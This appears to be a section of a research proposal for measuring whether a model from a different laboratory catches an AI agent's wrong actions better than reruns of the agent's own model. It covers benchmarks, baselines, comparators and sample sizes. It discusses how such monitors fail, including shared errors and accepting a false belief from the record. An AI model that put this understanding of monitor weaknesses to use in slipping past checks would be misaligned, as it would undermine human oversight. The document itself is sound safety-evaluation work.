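The experiment should measure how many more of an agent's wrong actions a model from another laboratory catches than a second run of the agent's own model does at equal cost. It needs leading models from at least three laboratories, each taking a turn as the acting model while the others check it. A weaker model from the acting model's own family would help separate the effect of ability from that of origin. The model versions have to stay fixed, or the researchers have to repeat some requests to measure how much the models' answers change over time. When Li and colleagues reran one commercial system after five days, 3.7% of its choices had changed.

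Saved states are the best starting point because every model can then propose its next action from the same history. *AgentAbstain*, by Liu and colleagues, has suitable tasks. Of its 263 task pairs, 131 involve tools that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 97 the reason to stop emerges only during the task. The test should also include the ambiguous scenarios that He and Yu set aside, along with plenty of routine requests. A set containing only tasks designed to trip up the agent would give a misleading correlation between the models' errors and too few chances to observe false alarms.

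Some of the saved histories should already contain a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to trace each failure to its origin. The first error typically came 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on the contradiction. A checking model that reads the record afresh might notice the contradiction or might accept the false belief.

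Each state needs a list of acceptable actions, because graders with a single correct answer would mark good alternatives as errors. For precise requests, software can run the action on a copy of the system and test conditions such as whether the database can still be restored. For vague requests, several people should decide which actions are acceptable, including asking the user as an option, before they see any proposals. Researchers have to grade matching proposals as well as differing ones, because when models make the same error, their proposals match.

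Once the proposals exist, researchers can try every comparator on them with little extra work. The comparators should include exact matching, normalised matching, a comparison of the resulting files or records, and a language model that is given only the mismatches. No comparator should count invalid actions as matching.

The most important baseline is more runs of the acting model. If one proposal from the checking model costs as much as three from the acting model, the baseline should get three extra runs, with enough randomness for them to differ. Other baselines should include having the checking model review the proposed action instead of proposing its own, using the acting model's stated confidence, and running the strongest single model without a check. A method that blocks more actions catches more errors by chance, so researchers should compare methods at the same false alarm rate,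 which they can adjust by taking several proposals from each model and varying how many have to match.

A gate could also score well merely because it holds actions on hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how well failure monitors distinguish good from bad runs of the same model on the same task. Testing several proposals per request would allow the same comparison for a gate.

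A moderately sized experiment would be enough. Suppose the other laboratory's model catches 70% of the acting model's errors, the extra runs catch 60%, and 30% of the errors are caught by only one method. Detecting this difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 235 wrong actions. If the acting model is wrong 5% of the time, the experiment needs roughly 4,700 requests, or more if many come from the same templates.

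Saved states can't show what happens after a hold, so a second stage should let agents work through whole tasks in a simulated company, with a simulated user who answers questions. The researchers would count completed tasks, lasting damage and interruptions. Leaving a customer with a cancelled flight and a held rebooking would count as damage, even if the gate was right to question the new flight.
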